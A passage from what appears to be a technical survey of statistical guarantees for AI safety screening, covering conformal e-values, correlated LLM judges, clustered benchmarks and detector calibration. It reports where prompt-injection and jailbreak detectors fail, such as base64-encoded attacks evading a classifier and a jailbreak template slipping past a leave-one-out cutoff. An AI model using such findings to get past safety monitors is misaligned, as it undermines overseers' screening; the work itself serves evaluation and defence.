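The e-values of Bashari and colleagues depend on a level that the evaluator fixes in advance. Post-hoc conformal selection, the method in *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates*, uses an e-value without such a level, so the evaluator can look at the possible lists of flags before choosing one. For a new output with a nonnegative score S, and calibration scores S₁, …, S_n, the e-value is

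e = (n + 1) × S/(S₁ + … + S_n + S)

The fraction is the new output's share of the total score. If the output is safe and exchangeable with the calibration outputs, all n + 1 shares have the same mean. The shares add up to 1, so that mean is 1/(n + 1), and the e-value has a mean of 1. Because this argument considers one new output at a time, it holds even if the safe new outputs depend on one another. The proof by Bashari and colleagues requires them to be jointly exchangeable with the calibration set.

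For every k, the method reports an estimated error rate for the list of the k outputs with the largest e-values:

estimate = m/(k × kth largest e-value)

The estimate for a list is the lowest α at which e-BH's condition holds for that list. With 10,000 outputs, if the 50th largest e-value is 800 and the 150th is 400, the estimates are 25% for the list of 50 and 16.7% for the list of 150. The evaluator may pick either list, or one whose length best fits the reviewers' time.

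The proof for e-BH showed that the FDP is at most α times the sum of the safe outputs' e-values divided by m. This inequality holds for all the lists at once, with each list's estimate in place of α. The ratio of the FDP to the reported estimate therefore has a mean of at most 1, however the evaluator chooses the list.

This guarantee does not imply that the FDR is at most the average estimate. Suppose that in half of all runs the estimate is 5% and no flags are wrong, and in the other half the estimate is 50% and every flag is wrong. The ratio of the FDP to the estimate is 0 in the first half and 2 in the second, so it averages 1, as the guarantee allows. But the FDR is 50%, and the average estimate is only 27.5%. *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* derives the more familiar bound on the FDR only as an approximation for estimates that vary little between runs. For independent data, it also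 proves that the probability that the FDP exceeds the estimate by any fixed margin goes to zero as the calibration set and the batch grow.

One experiment used sensor readings from the Space Shuttle and required the list to contain at least 10% of the batch. The method met this requirement in every run, and the ratio of the FDP to the estimate averaged close to 1. Choosing α after looking at ordinary conformal p-values pushed the average ratio above 1. Two alternatives with guarantees were more cautious than necessary. One chose α on half of the calibration data, and the other used a bound that holds for all lists at once. On a data set of molecules, the method always met the size requirement, but its FDP was noticeably higher than that of ordinary conformal selection with a matching fixed target.

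The scale of the scores affects this method's power but doesn't affect conformal p-values. The experiments on real data used the predicted odds raised to the power of 50 as the score. A prediction of 0.9 counts about 4 × 10¹⁷ times as much as one of 0.8, so the score works almost like a hard cutoff. No choice of scale can raise an e-value above n + 1.

### Nine judges and two effective votes

Even when evidence is combined validly, adding more judges may add little evidence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, the majority label from 100 human annotators served as the correct answer.

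Kohli measured the correlation between the errors of every two judges and converted the average, 0.391, into an effective number of independent judges:

9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs (5.1%), whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such pair on average. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel with the same individual error rates but independent votes.

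With this average correlation, no number of judges could provide more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6, effective votes, and the first five already provide 1.96. Choosing one judge per model family didn't help, and the three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different developers. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the effective number to 1.94. The effective number was between 2.0 and 2.5 on two other sets of language questions and on a test of choosing the better of two answers, and the best judge beat the panel on all three. Kohli also tried smarter ways of weighting the votes, but the stable ones closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

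None of these tasks was a safety screening, and the judges are no longer the strongest models. But stronger models may not make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers.

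Correlations of this size rule out multiplying the judges' e-values as if they were independent. Suppose each of nine judges wrongly flags 32.5% of safe outputs, the average error rate in Kohli's panel, and all nine do so together for 5.1% of them. An all-or-nothing e-value for one judge is 1/0.325 = 3.08 if the judge flags the output and 0 otherwise. The product of the nine e-values is about 24,700 when all nine judges flag the output, so its mean for safe outputs is about 1,260 instead of 1. The average of the nine e-values is valid but never exceeds 3.08, which is far too small for e-BH unless the judges flag a large part of the batch.

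Combining the votes before calibrating is often better. The evaluator can count the judges who flag an output and rank that count among the counts for calibration outputs. The resulting p-value is valid even if the judges are correlated, because the same panel judged the calibration outputs. In this example, a unanimous flag would get a p-value of about 0.05, whereas multiplying the nine error rates would give 0.00004.

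No method of combining judges removes a bias that they all share. If every judge mistakes some kind of harmful answer for a harmless one, the p-values for such answers will be large and the e-values small. Labels from the same judges wouldn't reveal the mistake either. Kim and colleagues observed a similar effect when they used one model's answers to grade other models. This method overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grading model, because it counted mistakes they shared with that model as correct.

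### Combining hallucination scores

Several scores can still be useful when the evaluator doesn't know which one will work. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025; published at ACL in July 2026) combines four scores that predict whether a model will answer a question incorrectly. All four measure how much 20 sampled answers to the question disagree, for example in meaning or wording.

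The null hypothesis is that the model is unlikely to hallucinate on the question. The calibration set consists of questions on which at least 18 of the 20 answers overlapped sufficiently with a reference answer. Each of the four scores gives a conformal p-value, and the method applies the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure to each question's four p-values. At a 10% false alarm rate, and ignoring a small safety margin, it raises an alarm if the smallest p-value is at most 0.012, the second smallest at most 0.024, the third at most 0.036 or the largest at most 0.048. This is the same as merging the p-values with Hommel's rule. If the calibration set is large enough, the false alarm rate stays within the target with high probability over the choice of that set.

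The table shows the percentage of hallucination-prone questions that the method caught at a 10% false alarm rate with 1,000 calibration questions:

| Data set and model | Combined | Best single score | Worst single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA, Llama-2-13B | 71 | 71 | 57 |
| CoQA, Mistral-7B | 57 | 61 | 40 |
| CoQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 65 | 68 | 51 |
| CoQA, DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 68 | 73 | 55 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-2-13B | 86 | 85 | 30 |
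| TriviaQA, Mistral-7B | 82 | 85 | 45 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 88 | 87 | 57 |
| TriviaQA, DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 91 | 90 | 45 |

The combination is never much worse than the best individual score, although which score is best varies. Similarity in wording was the best score for DeepSeek on CoQA and the worst on TriviaQA. These figures don't measure the power of the guaranteed version, because Li and colleagues adjusted the cutoffs until the observed false alarm rate was 10% instead of using the theorem's stricter cutoffs. They also acknowledge that 1,000 calibration questions are too few for a strong guarantee.

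Here the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure runs across the scores for one question, so it controls the false alarm rate for each question, not the FDR across questions. When few questions cause hallucinations, most flags can still be wrong.

The evaluator could control the FDR under any dependence by merging the four p-values for each question with Hommel's rule and then applying Benjamini-Yekutieli across questions. The two corrections multiply the p-values by about 2.1 and 9.8. Flagging 100 of 10,000 questions at α = 0.1 would then require about 20,400 calibration questions, even if all four scores ranked those 100 above the whole calibration set. Averaging four conformal e-values of the kind Bashari and colleagues use would require only 999 in that case, provided their exchangeability assumption holds. With 3,999 calibration questions, the evaluator could flag a question even if only one of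 the four scores placed it above the calibration set.

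## Which correlations in an evaluation break the guarantees

Correlation can harm a screening in two ways. It can make the p-value or e-value of a single safe output invalid, so that small p-values or large e-values occur too often. It can also leave each value valid on its own but make the values dependent across outputs, which can break the screening's guarantee. The e-BH procedure protects against only the second problem, because it still needs each e-value to be valid.

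### A calibration set built from 50 templates

Suppose an evaluator writes 50 prompt templates, fills in each one 20 ways and gets 1,000 safe calibration outputs. The judge gives the 20 outputs from each template almost the same score, and scores differ much more between templates. The evaluator then tests a safe output from a 51st template, drawn in the same way as the others.

Each of the 51 templates is equally likely to have the highest scores, so the new output outscores the whole calibration set with probability 1/51, or about 2%. When it does, its conformal p-value is 1/1,001. A valid p-value would be that low at most 0.1% of the time.

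| Calibration templates that outscore the new output | p-value | Probability of a p-value this low | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 2.0% | 19.6 |
| 1 | 0.021 | 3.9% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 0.041 | 5.9% | 1.4 |
| 9 | 0.181 | 19.6% | 1.1 |

The error is largest for the smallest p-values, which matter most to BH. An e-value that equals 1,001 when the new output scores higher than every calibration output, and 0 otherwise, has a mean of 1,001/51 = 19.6 instead of 1. With T templates of b outputs each, the mean is (Tb + 1)/(T + 1), which is close to b when there are many templates. Adding more rewordings of the same templates makes the problem worse, and with 100 outputs per template the mean would be 98.

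To see the effect on the FDR, take a screening of 10,000 outputs at α = 0.1. The 100 unsafe outputs outscore everything else, and the 9,900 safe ones come from new templates, either one each or in groups of 20 with identical scores:

| Calibration outputs | Safe outputs under test | FDR of BH |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 templates, 1 output each | 9,900 templates, 1 output each | at most 9.9% |
| 1,000 templates, 1 output each | 495 templates, 20 outputs each | at most 9.9% |
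| 50 templates, 20 outputs each | 9,900 templates, 1 output each | about 53% |
| 50 templates, 20 outputs each | 495 templates, 20 outputs each | about 52% |

The FDR guarantee still holds here when the tested outputs are grouped, although the FDP varies more from run to run. The p-values stay PRDS because a lower score for one safe output means lower scores for the rest of its group and higher scores in the calibration set, so all the p-values move in the same direction. Grouping the calibration outputs does break the guarantee. The 100 unsafe outputs are enough for BH's cutoff to reach 0.001, so BH also flags every safe output that scores above all the calibration outputs, about 194 on average.

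In this case, e-BH flags the same outputs as BH. To flag 100 outputs, it requires each to have an e-value of at least 1,000, and every output that scores above all the calibration examples has an e-value of 1,001.

### Valid p-values that move together

An evaluator can get a valid p-value for an output from a new template by drawing one calibration output from each calibration template and ranking the new output among them. With 50 calibration templates, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51. But BH can still fail to control the false discovery rate when applied to these p-values.

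Lee and Ren (2026), in *Selection from Hierarchical Data with Conformal e-values*, study data in which groups are exchangeable with one another and so are the observations within each group. They call this hierarchical exchangeability. In their counterexample, each group has two members. The first has a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The second has the same value if the first lies between α/2 and α from either end of the range, and otherwise has one minus that value. With 100 calibration groups and one test group, BH had these false discovery rates over 10,000 repetitions:

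| Target | FDR of BH | Benjamini-Yekutieli limit for two tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.1% | 15% |
| 20% | 26.0% | 30% |
| 30% | 40.1% | 45% |

The construction follows the pattern that makes the Benjamini-Yekutieli bound exact for two outputs, in which a very small p-value occurs alone and moderately small ones occur in pairs. Two answers to one prompt would seldom produce this pattern. In Lee and Ren's ordinary simulations, with 200 calibration groups, BH on such p-values performed almost identically to e-BH on valid e-values, which kept the FDR within its target. The construction therefore shows that BH is not guaranteed to control the FDR at its target on these p-values, but it is weak evidence that BH would exceed the target in practice.

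The conformal e-values of Bashari and colleagues may not close this gap. They use a score cutoff chosen from the whole batch, so they can fail when BH does. If the evaluator chooses that cutoff with the BH rule in the earlier two-output example with α = 0.1, each output gets an e-value of 20 with probability 5%, when BH flags it alone, and 10 with probability 5%, when BH flags both. Its mean e-value is then 1.5, above the maximum of 1 that a valid e-value can have under the null. The e-value based on an output's share of the total score avoids this problem because it involves only one tested output at a time.

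### Three ways to divide the data

Whether a p-value is valid depends on which outputs the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about and how the evaluator divides the data.

**A random split of one pool.** The evaluator generates 2,000 safe outputs from 50 templates, 40 from each, and picks 1,000 at random for calibration. The random draw makes the calibration and test outputs exchangeable, however strongly they depend on one another. The top-scoring template almost certainly appears on both sides of the split, and a tested safe output outscores the whole calibration set with probability 1/1,001, as it should. The safe outputs are also jointly exchangeable, even if the pool contains unsafe outputs that resemble them, so BH keeps its FDR guarantee. But the guarantee covers only outputs from these 50 templates. The same calibration set gives a valid p-value for a 41st output from one of them,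 if the evaluator draws it like the others, but not for the first output from a new template.

A random split can also make a detector look much better than it is. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, built a set of 5,441 prompts, most of them combinations of 12 task templates and 48 short documents with an inserted instruction. A classifier trained on part of the data to recognise malicious instructions reached 100% accuracy on a random 10% held out from the training pool. About 70% of those held-out prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. On a test set with new documents, new instructions and three unseen types of attack, accuracy fell to 75.5%.

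That drop is mainly a loss of power. The classifier caught only 18% of the attacks that used encodings such as base64, while its false positive rate stayed low. The null hypothesis is that an output is safe, which assumes nothing about what unsafe outputs look like, so an unfamiliar kind of harm causes missed detections but doesn't invalidate the p-values. Bista and colleagues make the same distinction for phishing, where new attacks change the detection rate but a change in legitimate email undermines the false positive guarantee.

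In a **split by template**, the evaluator puts all of a template's outputs in either the calibration set or the test set. This suits an evaluator who wants to know about new templates from the same source, and the 50-template example uses it. The templates are exchangeable but the individual outputs are not, because each calibration output shares its template with 19 others in the calibration set, while the tested output shares its template with none of them. The usual conformal p-value is therefore invalid. Counting templates instead of outputs restores validity but makes the calibration set much smaller.

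**Calibrating on one benchmark and testing on another** makes both outputs and templates non-exchangeable, unless the two benchmarks happen to produce the same distribution of safe scores. The guarantee covers only new outputs like those in the calibration benchmark, so the false positive rate on the other benchmark can be above or below the target. In the email experiments of Bista and colleagues, BERT exceeded its 1% target on a new email collection. In one direction of transfer between collections, GPT-4o's false positive rate was 1.7% and Claude's was 0.6%.

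*SCOPE* (2026) lets a model judge abstain from comparisons it is unsure about, but its error rate can exceed the set limit when the test benchmark is harder than the calibration benchmark. With a 10% limit, calibrating on an easy benchmark and testing on a harder one gave error rates of up to 20%. In the reverse direction, error rates were between 3.5% and 6.7%, which meets the limit but loses power. Transferring the calibration between two benchmarks of similar difficulty worked. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) also found that a conformal filter for false claims wasn't robust when the calibration claims came from a different distribution from the test claims.

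False positive rates vary even more between kinds of harmless text. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers to recognise malicious prompts from the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B, using 18 data sets. Fomin then retrained them with one data set left out each time and tested them on that one. At the same cutoff, they wrongly flagged these shares of five entirely benign data sets:

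| Benign data set left out of training | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Dolly | 0.4% |
| OpenOrca | 2.0% |
| SoftAge | 4.9% |
| 10k Prompts | 7.6% |
| Enron emails | 17.4% |

With 9,900 safe outputs, the first rate would produce about 40 wrong flags and the last about 1,720. The classifiers also ranked prompts less accurately when the data set was new. A random malicious prompt then had a 91.2% chance of outscoring a random benign one, compared with 99.6% under ordinary cross-validation.

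An evaluator can look for a mismatch by training a classifier to tell calibration texts from test texts. If the two were exchangeable, the classifier would do no better than chance. Fomin identified a prompt's data set with 96.6% accuracy, and Bista and colleagues report 97.7% for a similar test on email sources. Accuracy this high rules out exchangeable texts, but p-values depend only on the judge's scores. The false positive rate can therefore stay within its target even when the texts differ, as Claude's 0.6% did.

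Calibrating on a public benchmark and then screening real traffic is probably the most common mismatch. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real users. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the user queries. Kaur notes that the comparison covers ordinary use, and that the benchmarks may resemble real attacks more closely.

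### The design effect

Correlation within groups also reduces how much an evaluator can learn from an average, such as a judge's false positive rate or a model's rate of unsafe answers. Suppose the outputs come in clusters of size b, and any two outputs in a cluster have correlation ρ. Each output has b − 1 partners, and each partner adds ρ to the variance, so the variance of the average is

1 + (b − 1)ρ

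times what it would be for independent outputs. Statisticians call this factor the design effect. Dividing the number of outputs by it gives the effective sample size. With clusters of 20 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so 1,000 outputs count as about 149. Generating more outputs from the same 50 templates barely helps. With 100 per template, 5,000 outputs count as 163, and no number of them can count as more than 50/0.3 = 167.

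A small conformal p-value depends on the few highest calibration scores, while the design effect describes averages, so replacing n = 1,000 with the effective sample size of 149 doesn't correct the p-value. If scores are jointly normal with ρ = 0.3, a template with one score in the top 0.1% usually has no other score there, and p-values of 1/1,001 are only slightly too common. If a handful of templates produce all the highest scores, these p-values are far too common even when the average correlation is low. Counting the templates that produced the top calibration scores is therefore a useful check.

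### Measured correlations between prompts

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposed that evaluators report clustered standard errors. The usual squared standard error treats all n questions as independent. Miller adds a correction for every pair of questions in the same cluster, which is the product of their two deviations from the average score, divided by n². If related questions tend to succeed or fail together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. For Anthropic's models on three capability benchmarks, the results were:

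| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered ÷ usual standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,000 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 700 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

The last column is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio. MGSM has ten translations of each question, so its ratio implies a correlation of about 0.28 between translations.

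Safety benchmarks often have clusters too, though their makers rarely measure how correlated the results are. AdvBench contains 24 questions about bombs, most of which differ by only a word or two, according to *LJ-Bench* (2026). The 600 test cases in *SameFact* (2026) come from 43 families of templates, about 14 cases per family. They also form 300 pairs whose two cases differ only in the fact that determines whether the proposed action is safe. If an evaluator screens both members of a pair, a safe output will tend to get the same score as an unsafe one. The usual proofs for BH don't cover this dependence, but it is positive and so probably does little harm.

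*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, checked its 200 harm-related queries for near-duplicates. It counted 162 distinct queries and concluded that intervals based on 200 would be too narrow by a factor of √(200/162) = 1.11. That factor may be too small, because the duplicates are concentrated in a few clusters, the largest with 12, 9 and 7 queries. When clusters differ in size, the b in the design effect is the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by n, which here is 2.43. If near-duplicates always got the same result, the intervals would be too narrow by a factor of √2.43 = 1.56, and the 200 queries would be equivalent to 82 independent ones. A factor of 1.11 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.16 within clusters.

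Many benchmarks have no labels for their clusters. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) infer the clusters from the text of the prompts in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*. They convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how tightly the embeddings cluster. Their statistic is about 0.5 for points scattered at random and approaches 1 for tight clusters. It was between 0.73 and 0.88 for four sets of attacks from Garak, a security testing tool, and between 0.61 and 0.66 for three parts of HarmBench.

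They also tested whether the clusters helped to predict results, because prompts with similar wording don't necessarily have correlated results. Their statistical model assumes that all prompts in a cluster have the same chance of success, treats the number of clusters as unknown and gives every cluster equal weight in the final average. They ran four Garak attack sets, with 25 samples per prompt, on two small language models. The clustered model's prediction errors were 4% to 73% lower than those of models without clusters. Under the clustered model, treating all prompts as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. For one attack on the language model Mamba-2.8B, the estimated success rate fell from 31% to about 25%, because a few large clusters had dominated the simple average.

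Correcting for clusters is hard when there are few of them. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions grouped in clusters. They drew 100 true success rates, generated 200 data sets of each size for every rate, and checked how often different intervals contained the true rate. The correlation within clusters varied between data sets and averaged about 0.6. Intervals that ignored the clusters contained the true rate too rarely, and intervals based on Miller's clustered standard errors did too when there was little data. Only a Bayesian interval that modelled the clusters contained the true rate as often as it should at every size, but it had an advantage because it assumed the same model that generated the data.

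Clustering is not always a problem. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined data from Arena, a site where users write their own prompts and vote on the answers. People rarely reuse a prompt there, and allowing for correlation within prompts left the standard errors practically unchanged.

### Repeated outputs from one prompt

Evaluators often sample several outputs per prompt, because a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. These outputs also form a cluster. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people in their answers, the correlation within a prompt was 0.258. With 20 outputs per prompt, the design effect was 5.90, so 2,400 outputs were equivalent to 407 independent ones. The correlation is close to the 0.3 in the example above, although the study wasn't a safety evaluation.

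Refusals also tend to repeat when the same prompt is sampled again. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that decisions to refuse or comply flipped between random seeds at a rate of 7.8% at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, and 19.4% at temperature 1. A single sample still misclassified 7.6% of prompts. Repeated samples therefore help an evaluator classify the prompt itself but add little information about other prompts.

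Published results often lack the detail needed to correct for this dependence. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts (95% confidence interval 0.33% to 3.09%). But Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in total, and the card doesn't give the number of bad responses. For one of the four prompts, about half the samples were bad. Users receive individual responses, so the missing per-response rate is more relevant. In nine public safety documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result with both an exact count of harmful cases and an exact total, and none that described the dependence between cases.

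Asking the same judge again has the same drawback. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) compared ten ratings of each item by one model, among items with the same true label. On its main data set, the correlation between ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Kohli's nine-judge panel showed that different judges also share many of their errors.

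### Which guarantee each correlation threatens

The table assumes ordinary conformal p-values unless otherwise noted. The last column refers to the simulated limits on the FDP at every threshold, which require joint exchangeability.

| Source of correlation | Each p-value or e-value alone | FDR of BH | FDR of e-BH | FDP limits for one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs share a calibration set and are jointly exchangeable with it | Valid | Controlled | Controlled | Hold |
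| Tested outputs share a template or prompt, calibration outputs don't | Valid p-values; e-values with a batch-wide cutoff may not be | Controlled under PRDS, otherwise needs the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction | Controlled if the e-values are valid alone | Fail |
| Calibration outputs share templates or prompts, tested outputs come from new ones | Invalid | Lost | Lost | Fail |
| A random split puts the same templates on both sides | Valid for those templates only | Controlled for those templates | Controlled for those templates | Hold for those templates |
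| Calibration outputs come from another benchmark or an earlier judging session | Possibly invalid | Lost | Lost | Fail |
| Safe outputs resemble unsafe ones in the same batch, but are jointly exchangeable with the calibration set | Valid p-values; e-values with a batch-wide cutoff may not be | Not covered by the usual proofs | Controlled if the e-values are valid alone | Hold |
| Judges share errors, and the evaluator calibrates their combined score | Valid | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
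| Judges share errors, and the evaluator multiplies their e-values | Invalid | Not applicable | Lost | Not applicable |

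## Screening methods for grouped prompts and changed prompt distributions

An evaluator whose calibration outputs come from 50 templates, 20 from each, can get valid p-values again by testing whole templates or by keeping only one calibration output per template.

### Testing whole templates

To test templates, the evaluator gives each one a single score, such as the highest score among its outputs, and ranks each new template among the calibration templates. The null hypothesis is that all of a template's outputs are safe, so the calibration templates must have only safe outputs. Each should have as many outputs as each new template, because the highest of 20 scores tends to exceed the highest of 5. Lee and Ren point out that BH then works as usual, with each template as one observation.

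The drawback is that with 50 calibration templates, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, however many outputs each template has. With 500 new templates and α = 0.1, BH then flags either no templates or at least 99. With 999 calibration templates, it could flag as few as five.

The guarantee applies to templates rather than individual outputs. Suppose BH flags ten templates with 20 outputs each, and nine of the templates contain exactly one unsafe output while the tenth contains none. The FDP is 10% for templates, but a reviewer who reads all 200 outputs will find only nine unsafe ones.

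To test individual outputs, the evaluator can rank each one against one randomly drawn output from each calibration template. With only 50 templates, BH would then have to flag at least 1,961 of 10,000 outputs to flag any, and its FDR can exceed the target when several tested outputs share a template. Testing only one output per new template would restore the FDR guarantee but leave the rest untested.

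### Subsampling conformal e-values

Lee and Ren's solution keeps the random draw but replaces the p-values with e-values. It assumes that the data are hierarchically exchangeable (between templates and within each one) and that the number of outputs in a template is unrelated to their content. The calibration templates can contain both safe and unsafe outputs, as in conformal selection.

Let K be the number of calibration templates and m the total number of tested outputs. For outputs from new template j, the method works as follows:

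1. Draw one output at random from each calibration template. Let C(t) be the number of drawn outputs that are safe and score at least t.
2. Let R₋ⱼ(t) be the number of tested outputs from all the *other* new templates that score at least t (counted as 1 if there are none).
3. Find Tⱼ, the lowest t at which (m/(K + 1)) × (1 + C(t))/R₋ⱼ(t) ≤ α₀.
4. Give each output from template j that scores at least Tⱼ an e-value of (K + 1)/(1 + C(Tⱼ)), and give the others 0.

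The evaluator uses the same calibration draw for every template, then runs e-BH on all the e-values together. Any α₀ fixed in advance is valid, but Lee and Ren recommend 0.9α, because with α₀ = α the e-values lie so close to the e-BH threshold that a small change can leave nothing flagged.

The e-values are valid because a safe tested output's e-value has a mean of at most 1. Together with the K drawn calibration outputs, the tested output forms a pool of K + 1 safe outputs. Suppose a total of 1 is split equally among the pool members that score at least Tⱼ, and the rest get 0. If the tested output scores at least Tⱼ, there are 1 + C(Tⱼ) such members, including itself, so its e-value is K + 1 times its share. The cutoff would be the same if any other member were the tested one, so every member has the same expected share. The shares add up to at most 1, so each expected share is at most 1/(K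 + 1), and the mean of the e-value is at most 1.

This is why R₋ⱼ excludes template j. Other outputs from template j resemble the tested one, so if they influenced the cutoff, the tested output would no longer be interchangeable with the calibration outputs. If each e-value is valid, e-BH controls the FDR under any dependence between the e-values.

Leaving the template out can make a safety test miss failures concentrated in one template. Suppose one new template is a successful jailbreak that produces 100 unsafe outputs, and all the other templates produce only safe ones. The cutoff for the jailbreak template doesn't use its own 100 high scores, so its outputs will usually get e-values of 0. The method works best when failures are spread over many templates.

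Lee and Ren tested these e-values in simulations with 20, 50 or 200 new groups, which had an average of 2, 7 or 12 members, at FDR targets from 5% to 25%. The e-values kept the FDR within its target and performed almost identically to BH on p-values. Lee and Ren also tried to identify Californians with incomes above $50,000, using 650 calibration groups defined by features such as occupation. The average FDP over 500 random draws was again within the target.

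### Using all the calibration outputs

Which outputs are flagged depends partly on the random draw. When Lee and Ren redrew the calibration outputs 50 times for each simulated data set, the FDP varied fairly little, but they warn that results can be unstable with few groups. Averaging the e-values over several draws is valid but often loses much power, as can happen when averaging over random splits.

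Their second method, hierarchical conformal e-values, uses every calibration output and involves no random draw. Let A(t) be the sum, over the calibration templates, of the share of each template's outputs that are safe and score at least t. A template with 100 outputs thus has no more influence than one with 5. An output from template j gets

e = (K + 1)/(1 + A(Tⱼ⁻))

if it scores at least Tⱼ⁺, and 0 otherwise. Each cutoff is the lowest t at which

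(m₋ⱼ/(K + 1)) × (A(t) + s)/R₋ⱼ(t) ≤ α₀

where m₋ⱼ is the number of tested outputs from the other new templates, s = 1 for Tⱼ⁺ and s = 0 for Tⱼ⁻.

An ideal cutoff would treat template j like the calibration templates by including the share of template j's outputs that are safe and score at least t. The evaluator doesn't know this share, but it lies between 0 and 1, so the ideal cutoff lies between Tⱼ⁻ and Tⱼ⁺. Using the stricter cutoff for the tested output and the looser one for the calibration outputs keeps the e-value valid but makes it smaller.

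In the simulations, the hierarchical e-values kept the FDR within its target but had less power than the subsampling e-values. An evaluator with hundreds of calibration templates would probably do better with subsampling, since the instability that the hierarchical method avoids is then small. Having few templates limits both methods. With K = 50, no e-value can exceed 51, so e-BH at α = 0.1 flags either none or at least 1,961 of 10,000 outputs.

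Lee and Ren also test templates and outputs together. The average e-value of a template's outputs is an e-value for the hypothesis that all of them are safe. The evaluator can run e-BH on these averages and the outputs' own e-values together, which controls the FDR over flagged templates and outputs combined.

### Calibrating on paraphrases

Punjabi's *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (ICML 2026) uses benign paraphrases of a prompt as the reference set and treats them as exchangeable. If they are, ranking the prompt's detector score among the paraphrases' scores gives a valid p-value for any detector, and each prompt gets its own threshold.

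Punjabi audited five detectors: Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4. The harmless test material consisted of 150 prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, two collections of prompts that look harmful but aren't, and paraphrases of them. The attacks came from a benchmark called JailbreakBench. The ranges below are across detectors:

| | Default threshold | Per-prompt calibration |
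|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts flagged | 5% to 92% | 11% to 23% |
| Attacks flagged | 36% to 100% | 10% to 42% |

After calibration, four of the detectors flagged only 10% to 14% of attacks, no better than the rate at which calibrated detectors flagged harmless prompts. Llama Guard 4 still flagged 42%. Much of the detectors' apparent ability to catch attacks therefore came from thresholds that also rejected many harmless prompts, at least on prompts chosen to look suspicious.

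Paraphrases made from the same prompt by the same process can be exchangeable with one another, but the original prompt is generally not exchangeable with them because they all derive from it. For example, many paraphrases of the harmless question "How do I kill a Python process?" will replace "kill" with "stop", so the original will tend to score higher than its paraphrases and get a p-value that is too small.

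If the prompts were exchangeable, their ranks would be uniformly distributed for any detector, even a bad one, apart from the effect of ties. In the audit, Punjabi found a clear departure from uniformity for all five detectors, with a maximum gap of 0.13 to 0.28 between the observed and expected cumulative distributions. Unless ties explain the gap, it is evidence against exchangeability.

Power can also be low. If the reference set for an attack consists of rewordings of that attack, an ideal detector would give them all the same high score. It couldn't distinguish the attack from its reference set, so it would flag attacks no more often than chance. A reference set of harmless prompts on the same topic would avoid this, but those prompts are even less likely to be exchangeable with the one under test.

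Per-prompt calibration controls the false positive rate, not the FDR. If 1% of prompts were attacks, 96% of flags would be false even for a detector that flagged 42% of attacks and 11% of harmless prompts, the best figures in the calibrated column. Running BH on the p-values could lower that share, but flagging 100 of 10,000 prompts at α = 0.1 would require 999 paraphrases of each prompt, or about 10 million in total.

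### Weighted conformal p-values

All these methods assume that new prompts resemble the old ones, at least at the level of templates. Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, allow the mix of prompts to change. They assume covariate shift, which in safety screening means that some observed features x of a prompt, such as its topic, become more or less common, but safe outputs with the same x keep the same distribution of scores.

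Each calibration output gets a weight w(x), the likelihood ratio between the new and old distributions of x among safe outputs. If a topic makes up 10% of the safe calibration outputs and 50% of the safe outputs under test, its weight is 5. The p-value of a new output with features x is

p = (w(x) + total weight of calibration outputs scoring at least as high) / (w(x) + total weight of all calibration outputs)

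With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal p-value. The validity proof is also similar. If we pool the calibration outputs with a safe new output and don't know which is which, each output is the new one with probability proportional to its weight, instead of with equal probability.

Weighting makes it harder to get small p-values for the kinds of prompts that are rare in the calibration set. With 1,000 calibration outputs, the smallest possible p-values would be:

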